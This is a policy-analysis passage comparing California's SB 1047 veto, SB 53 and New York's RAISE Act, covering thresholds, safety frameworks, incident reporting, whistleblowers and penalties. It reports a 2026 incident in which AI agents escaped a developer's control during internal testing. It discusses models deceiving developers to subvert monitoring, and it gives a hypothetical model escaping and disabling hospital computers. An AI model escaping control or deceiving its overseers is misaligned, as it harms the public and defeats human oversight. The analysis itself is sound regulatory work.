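Newsom presented the choice as regulating models by their cost and computing power or by their actual risk. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small specialized model might be just as dangerous.

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. As a result, he said, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

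Finally, he wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He expected some of it to come from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and from risk analyses by California's own agencies. Unlike many opponents, he did not dismiss the danger. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

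### Is size a poor measure of danger?

Newsom was right that training compute is an imperfect guide to danger, and developments soon after the veto strengthened his point. Developers found that they could improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it worked on a problem, which a count of training operations does not include. The Chinese company DeepSeek also showed that it could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before.

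Supporters noticed at once that Newsom was faulting the bill for covering too little, which does not justify leaving the largest models alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who backed the bill in the newsletter thezvi, asked whether anyone believed Newsom would have signed a version with a lower threshold. He quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that there were good reasons to spare cheaper models, such as keeping the field open to startups. If small models were also dangerous, the legislature could have extended the law to them later.

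Newsom later signed SB 53, which is open to the same objection. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. A small company with a dangerous specialized model therefore escapes SB 53 just as it would have escaped SB 1047, and the risk of a false sense of security is at least as great.

A partial defense of the change is that SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. A blunt threshold may be good enough for that, since drawing the line in the wrong place does less damage than it would under a law that could block a release. But this defense is about how strict SB 1047 was, and Newsom's message objected to the threshold itself.

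### Does the use matter more than the model?

Newsom was right that many harms depend on how a model is used. The same model needs different rules when it screens job applicants than when it drafts menus. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and other opponents similarly wrote that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

The argument works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A person who wants help with a pathogen can use a general chatbot and does not need a system deployed by a hospital or a power company. Mowshowitz added that the bill regulated no functions at all. A developer would have tested the whole model before release, and a customer could then have used it for customer service with no further duty under the bill.

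He also warned that Newsom's alternative might burden ordinary businesses more than SB 1047 would. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who thought at least part of Newsom's message was sincere, gave the same warning. He pointed to state contractors, who already had to document all their uses of generative AI under one of Newsom's executive orders. A law of that kind would apply to thousands of companies that use AI, far more than the few developers of the largest models that SB 1047 would have covered.

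Newsom has not kept to this principle since the veto. SB 53 applies to a frontier model however customers use it, and even covers the developer's internal use. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that still defends the veto, complains that he broke the principle again in 2026 with an order on state purchasing. Under that order, the state is to write certifications for AI vendors, with the same terms for a tool that summarizes meetings as for one that predicts crime. The order is weaker evidence than SB 53, since a government choosing its suppliers is not regulating an industry. The break-in at Hugging Face also counts against relying on context, because OpenAI's agents got out during an internal test, before any customer had deployed them.

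### Was there enough evidence?

In September 2024 no AI model had contributed to a catastrophe of the kind the bill described, and experts disagreed about whether one soon would. Newsom could reasonably want to know more before imposing duties that courts would have to interpret. Supporters answered that the evidence might arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues thought some of the risks could emerge within years, and predicted that the next generation of models would show within a year that weakening the bill had been a mistake.

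That forecast was roughly right about capabilities. By June 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 percent of expert virologists, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These findings came from the companies' own tests and from outside researchers, and none of them involved an actual attack.

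Bommasani and colleagues, writing for the group Newsom had convened to supply the missing evidence, rejected the idea that lawmakers must wait for harm to occur. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. By that standard, Wiener already had some evidence in 2024, though less than he would have had a year later.

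So this reason holds up better than the other two, but only as a case for delay. Newsom acted on the evidence once he had it, but the delay left California without a binding safety law for frontier developers for the 15 months between the veto and the day SB 53 took effect.

### Did industry pressure decide it?

Many supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. Piper wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists". Mowshowitz offered three possible motives: lobbying, presidential ambition, and a sincere fear of harming the industry.

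Some of the evidence does point toward industry influence:

- Large AI companies and investors lobbied hard for a veto, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, publicly thanked Newsom afterwards.
- Weeks before the veto, Newsom had worried aloud about the bill's "chilling effect", which suggests that he thought it too strict, but his message criticized it for covering too few models.
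- He chose Li to help lead the expert group. She was a vocal opponent of the bill whose own AI startup had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) noted. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers, according to Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*.
- The law he later signed was narrower than the one he had called too narrow.

Other facts fit this explanation less well. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, and Wiener had told Lofgren that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the AI bills then pending. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of two industry groups. Li's group wrote a report favoring new duties for developers. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 gave their own reasons, although they relied partly on Li's op-ed.

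Nobody has produced evidence that Newsom traded the veto for support. He would have acted in much the same way whether he gave in to the industry or found its warnings persuasive, and in his veto message he openly cited the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. The record makes it unlikely that his complaint about small models decided the matter. Concern for California's AI industry explains both the veto and the milder law that followed.

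### What the participants say now

After the 2026 break-in, Wiener and Bores, who wrote the California and New York bills, both told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the veto was a mistake. Wiener said that critics had dismissed the risks as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

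Khanna and Lofgren told the same outlet that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI, and wants a national institute with authority over reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. Most of the other members who signed the August 2024 letter declined to comment or did not reply. Newsom's office said he had since signed SB 53, which its designers meant the state to update as threats changed.

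These judgments come mostly from people defending their earlier positions, and Wiener was running for Pelosi's seat in Congress when he gave his. But the break-in refutes the claim that agents escaping a developer's control were a fantasy. It provides little evidence about biological weapons, or about whether the audits and safety plans in SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in.

### The expert group and "trust but verify"

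On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li would help lead an effort to design better rules. Her co-leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 public comments, and released its final report on June 17. In the report, the group took no position on any particular bill.

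Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, so the state should let them design their own safety practices and require them to explain those practices publicly. But developers have a commercial interest in what they report, so outsiders need ways to check it. The report's cautionary examples are the tobacco and oil companies, which hid much of what they knew about their products' harms from the public. Several commenters thought this comparison unfair to AI companies, many of which already published safety reports. Bommasani and colleagues replied that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

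The California Report on Frontier AI Policy found that voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. It cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. Their average scores were 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced those risks. Companies already had much of the missing information, so publishing it would cost them little.

The report relies on independent researchers, employees and incident reports for verification. Researchers can test models, but companies' terms of service often forbid it, so Bommasani and colleagues suggested legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Employees can expose problems that a company hides. The report suggests that lawmakers consider protecting them even when the company has broken no law, for example if it releases a model in breach of its own safety policy. Developers would have to report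 serious incidents to the government, and users could do so voluntarily.

Bommasani and colleagues advised the state to start with a short, precise list of reportable incidents and add to it with experience. In other industries, broad criteria had produced so many reports that regulators missed the important ones. But a short list may omit new kinds of incidents.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy does not settle the dispute over thresholds in Newsom's favor. It says training compute should not be used alone and works best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination. It also advises caution about thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build a powerful model. SB 53 nevertheless uses both training compute and company size.

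SB 1047 had included much of this, such as published safety plans, outside audits, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The report did not call for the bill's more coercive parts, such as the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Ziosi and colleagues say the new approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so that the state doesn't have to choose between acting too early and too late.

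Wiener took up the recommendations within weeks. Until then, SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. On July 9, 2025, he announced amendments, described in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that would make large developers publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations. These developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for a year earlier.

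## What does SB 53 require of developers?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on the risks of each new model they release. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the state. The law sets no safety standards of its own, and it bars a company from releasing a dangerous model only if the company's own plan does.

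### How the text changed in 2025

Through the spring of 2025, SB 53 protected whistleblowers at companies that had trained a model using at least $100 million worth of computing power. It also created a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing service first proposed in SB 1047. The bill's sponsors argued that a company's researchers would probably be the first to learn of a danger to the public, and that their contracts might stop them from telling anyone. An early Senate analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists no opponents. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. That version did not require developers to publish a safety plan or report incidents.

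Senator Scott Wiener added those duties in July, presenting them as a way to turn the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July text covered everyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. It required them to describe their tests "in specific detail" and publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, they would have to explain why they were releasing it anyway.

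The committee amended the bill on July 16 to require yearly independent audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that the new AI auditing industry had time to grow. The amendments also gave developers 24 hours to report emergencies and added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare startups. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model, though the bill did not require them to have that ability. The Assembly committees on judiciary (12 to 0), privacy (10 to 0) and appropriations (11 to 1) approved the bill that summer.

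Amendments in early September removed the audits and much else. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined the new text on September 11, the day before the full Assembly passed it, and explained that the changes responded to opponents' concerns. The main ones were these:

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | None, then $100 million | $500 million |
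| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Cyberattacks that count toward catastrophic risk | The model carries out an attack or helps with one | The model carries out an attack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt |
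| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Agency that receives incident reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Some employees |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

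Lowering the casualty threshold broadened the law, but the change to cyberattacks narrowed it. A model helping a person attack a power grid could be a catastrophic risk under the July text, but under the enacted text it may not count if the person closely directed the model, however much damage the attack did.

Dropping the audits has had no practical effect so far, since they would not have begun until 2030. But it left the law with no regular outside check on whether companies keep their promises.

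### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. In its letter of support, the company wrote that SB 53 would formalize what Anthropic and several rivals already did. It worried that without a law, competition would give developers a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It had little to lose by supporting the bill, because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and the law would bind competitors that did less.

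The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that the law's coverage should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's revenue, and cited the warning from Newsom's expert group that small companies can build dangerous models. This was a fair criticism, although acting on it would have brought more companies under the law. The groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. The legislature did not add the 60-day period, but the statute ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation.

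The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, called the July definition of catastrophic risk vague. It also said that detailed plans for every conceivable misuse would divert effort from real harms. The September amendments partly addressed both complaints by narrowing the definition and dropping the requirement for specific detail.

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. The committee's explanation of the amendments is consistent with that. The committee also noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, since the new text had appeared only late the week before.

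### Which duties apply to which developers

The text that the California Legislature enacted begins at section 22757.10 of the state's Business and Professions Code, with the whistleblower rules in the Labor Code. It puts some duties on every frontier developer and adds others for large ones:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework |
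| New models | Publish a transparency report with basic facts | Add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Internal use | No duty | Send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents | No further duty |
| Public statements | Do not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Do not mislead anyone about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish covered employees, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous reporting channel |
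| Civil penalty | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A startup that trains a frontier model must still report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no fine if it fails to. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a startup whose revenue passed $500 million in 2026 would become a large developer, with heavier duties, at the start of 2027.

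### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
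- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
- securing unreleased weights against anyone, inside or outside the company, who might alter or transfer them without permission;
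- identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
- governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The company decides what to write under each heading. The privacy committee said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Two companies could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply. A company that rarely used outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so.

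How much detail a framework needs is also unsettled. The July draft required specific detail, while the enacted text requires only a description of how a developer "approaches" each subject. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices California still has to make as it puts the law into effect. The attorney general can check whether a company kept a promise of two weeks of outside testing before every release, but not whether it kept a promise of "appropriate" testing. Because companies must follow the frameworks they write, cautious lawyers have a reason to keep them vague, although a vague framework may look bad beside a rival's.

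Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially change one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't require them to publish the change before acting on it, so a company could loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day, and explain the change up to four weeks later, too late for the public to object before the release.

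### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer therefore doesn't need to publish a report to give outside testers early access or to use the model internally.

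The developer must publish the report by the time it releases the model. The report contains seven basic items, nearly all of which most companies would put on a product page anyway: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

The more useful part applies only to large developers, who must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow their framework. A company may put all this in a system card, the long document that many developers already publish with a new model.

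Unlike the enacted law, the July draft would have required developers to disclose how much time and access outside testers had, whether the testers were independent, and whether the company had limited what they could tell the public or the government. Under the enacted law, a developer can report that outsiders tested a model without saying how long they had to test it.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

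### Risks from internal use

SB 53 requires the transparency report only when a model is released, so it has a separate rule for models that a company uses internally. Large developers must summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response.

The default schedule is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The duty covers "any" assessments, so a developer has to summarize only those it has made. The statute leaves the frequency of assessments to the developer's framework.

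The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them, and they are exempt from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The trade groups still objected that reporting every three months was unnecessary and that the office would become a target for hackers and foreign governments. Summaries carry less of that risk than full assessments would, but they also give the state less information. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal that accepts both these summaries and incident reports.

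### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. The statute defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them (copies them out), and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
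4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An injury to one person is enough for the first and third, but the second, on its natural reading, requires harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion in property damage.

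The fourth is the only one that can apply before anyone has been harmed. The model must have deceived its own developer, so deceiving a customer or another company does not count. Developers also don't have to report deception that occurs in a test set up to look for it. Finally, the developer must conclude that the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment. The July draft did not include this last condition.

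Serious events can fall outside all four definitions. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt as a result. If a model escaped its developer's control and did $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the fourth definition applied. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the break-in at Hugging Face was not covered either. In November 2026, California officials recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the four definitions remain the law.

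A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The privacy committee expected developers to make both reports, because the police can respond faster than the office.

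The report has to give the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law asks for little detail and lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, which addresses the trade groups' complaint that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. A harder problem is that the statute does not define "discovering". A company that knows its model escaped, but is still investigating whether the escape caused an injury, could argue that the 15 days have not started.

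Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Like the summaries on internal use, incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Californians might therefore never learn which company had an incident, unless the company or a journalist tells them.

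### False statements and broken promises

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban seems to cover blog posts and executives' interviews, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires. A statement is exempt only if the company made it honestly and had reasonable grounds for it at the time, so an honest but careless statement could still break the law.

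A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, even if no harm results and the developer never lied about it. For example, if a company's framework says that outside experts will check before release whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, the company violates SB 53 by skipping that test to meet a launch date. Before SB 53, a company that did this might have faced only bad publicity.

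The attorney general has to find out about a skipped test before acting on it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough." The criticism is fair for what happens inside a company, but anyone can check whether a framework or transparency report is missing.

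### Whistleblowers

SB 53 does not require audits, so it relies heavily on employees to report companies that break their promises. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a danger or a violation, or use a contract or company policy to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

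SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. They do not extend to an employee who goes to a newspaper.

A "covered employee" is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code uses its own, slightly wider definition of such incidents, which also applies to general-purpose models below the compute threshold and includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage. The wider definition was probably left over from the summer drafts. It slightly extends coverage, because someone who guards a smaller model's weights can be a covered employee.

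Even so, the definition leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. It does not cover engineers who train models but have no responsibility for safety, or contractors, who include many of the outside testers that companies hire to look for dangerous behavior. Only the summer drafts protected contractors, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes the law as doing so. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

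Other employees still have some protection. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees who report violations of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. An engineer who saw the company violate its framework could rely on the older statute, because violating the framework is now illegal. But neither provision would protect an engineer who believed a model was dangerous if the company had broken no rule. Newsom's expert group had raised this situation when it suggested protecting reports about risks as well as violations.

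The trade groups thought the older statute was enough. They also argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so nobody could tell in advance which reports the law would protect. Existing law, by contrast, depends on whether someone has acted illegally.

SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for covered employees to win. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while a case is pending, taking into account whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. They can also order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

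Every frontier developer must inform covered employees of these rights, either by a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to each person who makes one. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except with those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

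### Penalties

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies if the company:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

The September amendments cut the maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million, so accounts based on the summer drafts may give the higher figure. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. The total could be higher, because the statute leaves unclear whether a framework that stays unpublished for 100 days is one violation or 100, and a court would have to decide.

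Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, although SB 53 leaves intact any rights that customers, rivals and injured people have under other laws. The act does not authorize the attorney general to halt a release or order a model shut down. For a company with billions in revenue, the fine is a weak deterrent. Such a company may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and the chance that an injured person's lawyers would cite the same broken promise in another case.

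Before the bill passed, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, estimated that its share of the work would take eight staff and about $2 million a year. That estimate included handling incident reports, a task the legislature later gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

### Local rules and federal standards

SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco could not, for instance, require audits of the AI companies based there. Local governments can still regulate other aspects of AI, such as how their own police use it.

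SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting rules and aims to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated standard satisfies the state's reporting rules by meeting it. A developer that then fails to meet the standard violates California law, so the state could enforce federal guidance that the federal government treats as voluntary.

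The arrangement covers only incident reports. A developer that followed a designated federal standard would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports in California.

### Annual state reports and CalCompute

Three state bodies must report every year, starting in 2027. Two of them are the Office of Emergency Services, which will report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general, who will report on whistleblower reports. Both must combine the information and remove names before sending it to the legislature and the governor. Their reports may contain little detail because there are so few frontier developers that even a short description of one incident could identify the company.

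The Department of Technology has until January 1, 2027, to deliver its first recommendations on whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let a developer determine before training whether the law will apply. The department can only advise, so the 10^26 threshold will stay until the legislature passes another law, even if smaller models become as dangerous as today's largest.

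SB 53 keeps SB 1047's provisions on CalCompute largely unchanged. A consortium must still plan the computing cluster, now by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work. The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning would cost $2.5 million. Building the cluster would require a further decision and much more money.

### An example: from training to an incident

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and already sells frontier models, so it has published a framework. In 2027 it trains a new model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It sends its summaries on internal use at the end of each quarter.

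| Date in 2027 | Event | What the company owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Training begins | No filing, but it must follow its framework, including its security for unreleased weights | Nobody |
| March 8 | Engineers start using the model widely to write the company's software | The review of risks and safeguards that its framework describes | Nobody outside the company |
| March 31 | The quarter ends | A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
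| June 15 | The company releases the model | A transparency report, that day or earlier | The public |
| August 5 | The company discovers that a copy it was running internally escaped its control and disabled a hospital's computers, injuring a patient and leaving others in danger | A warning within 24 hours | Police or a public safety agency |
| August 20 | Fifteen days have passed since the discovery | An incident report | Office of Emergency Services |
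| September 1 | The company changes its framework in response | The new version and a justification, by October 1 | The public |

The August event qualifies because the company lost control of a frontier model and someone was hurt. The company must state in its incident report that the escape involved internal use. If it later learns that a second patient was injured, it may amend the report. A member of its safety team who thinks the report is misleading can go to the attorney general, and the company must not retaliate.

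If the company missed the August 20 deadline and had also skipped a containment test it promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, or $2 million in all. SB 53 would not penalize the company just because its model escaped control and disabled the hospital's computers.

If the hospital had switched to paper records in time and nobody had been hurt, the company would probably not have had to report the incident to the state, even if the repairs cost $20 million. It would have had to report it only if the model had escaped by deceiving the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

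## What does the RAISE Act require, and how was it rewritten?

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require nearly the same things of frontier developers as SB 53. New York adds a registration requirement, a regulator that can write further rules, and a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it only after the legislature agreed to a rewrite that dropped the ban.

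### The bill that passed in June 2025

The June bill imposed duties on "large developers," which it defined by spending on computing rather than by revenue. A company qualified if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The New York State Senate's text of the bill defined a frontier model using SB 1047's thresholds for a covered model of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The developer estimated the cost itself and counted only the final training run, so it could leave out experiments and failed attempts.

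The definition also included distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as one itself if its computing cost more than $5 million. This looks like a response to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored small models. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered the cheaper versions that big companies make of their own models, because only large developers had duties. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer unless its total spending on such computing passed $100 million.

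Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol describing its protections against critical harm, its defenses against sophisticated hackers, and its tests. In its tests, the developer had to consider whether the model could evade control, and whether someone could make it more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or using it to build another frontier model. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and, on request, show the attorney general or the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. It also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

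The ban covered any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included a company's own use of the model, except to develop it, evaluate models or comply with the law. A company could therefore have broken the law by using an unsafe model to write internal software, even if no customer ever used the model.

Opponents of SB 1047 had complained that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. New York's bill partly addressed this complaint. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

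Large developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The list of incidents resembled SB 1047's and included a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the company's controls. Such an event counted as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a company might have had to report it before anyone was hurt.

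New York's bill would have let the attorney general seek a court order and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same maximum fines for a model that cost $100 million to train, but unlike New York's bill, it limited them to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

The June text did not require outside audits, protect whistleblowers, or require developers to be able to shut a model down. Some summaries, including the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, nevertheless list outside audits among its requirements.

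### Hochul's objection and the replacement

On December 11, 2025, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had reviewed the document, that Hochul's proposal crossed out the original bill and replaced it with language nearly identical to SB 53. Hochul signed the June bill eight days later and attached a memorandum explaining the deal. In the memorandum, she objected that the bill was not specific enough and wrote that the legislature had agreed to require published frameworks with "standardized criteria" and incident reports within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memorandum at length.

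Her complaint had some basis. The June bill required companies to use "appropriate" safeguards and avoid "unreasonable" risk without defining either word, and a company that misjudged them faced a $10 million fine even if nobody was hurt. The replacement is more specific about what a safety plan must discuss. But it deleted the vague ban on unreasonable risk, when the legislature could have defined the terms or told a regulator to define them.

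Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment, S. 8828 in the Senate and A. 9449 in the Assembly, on January 6, 2026. The second house passed it on March 11, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on March 27. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
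| Distilled models | Covered if their computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only if their own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, unless the company's own framework contains one |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No rule |
| State access to the full safety plan | On request | No express right |
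| Who reports incidents | Large developers | Every frontier developer |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if someone dies or is hurt |
| False statements | Banned if the company knows they are false or misleading and they concern required documents | Banned wherever the company makes them, unless honest and reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
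| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |

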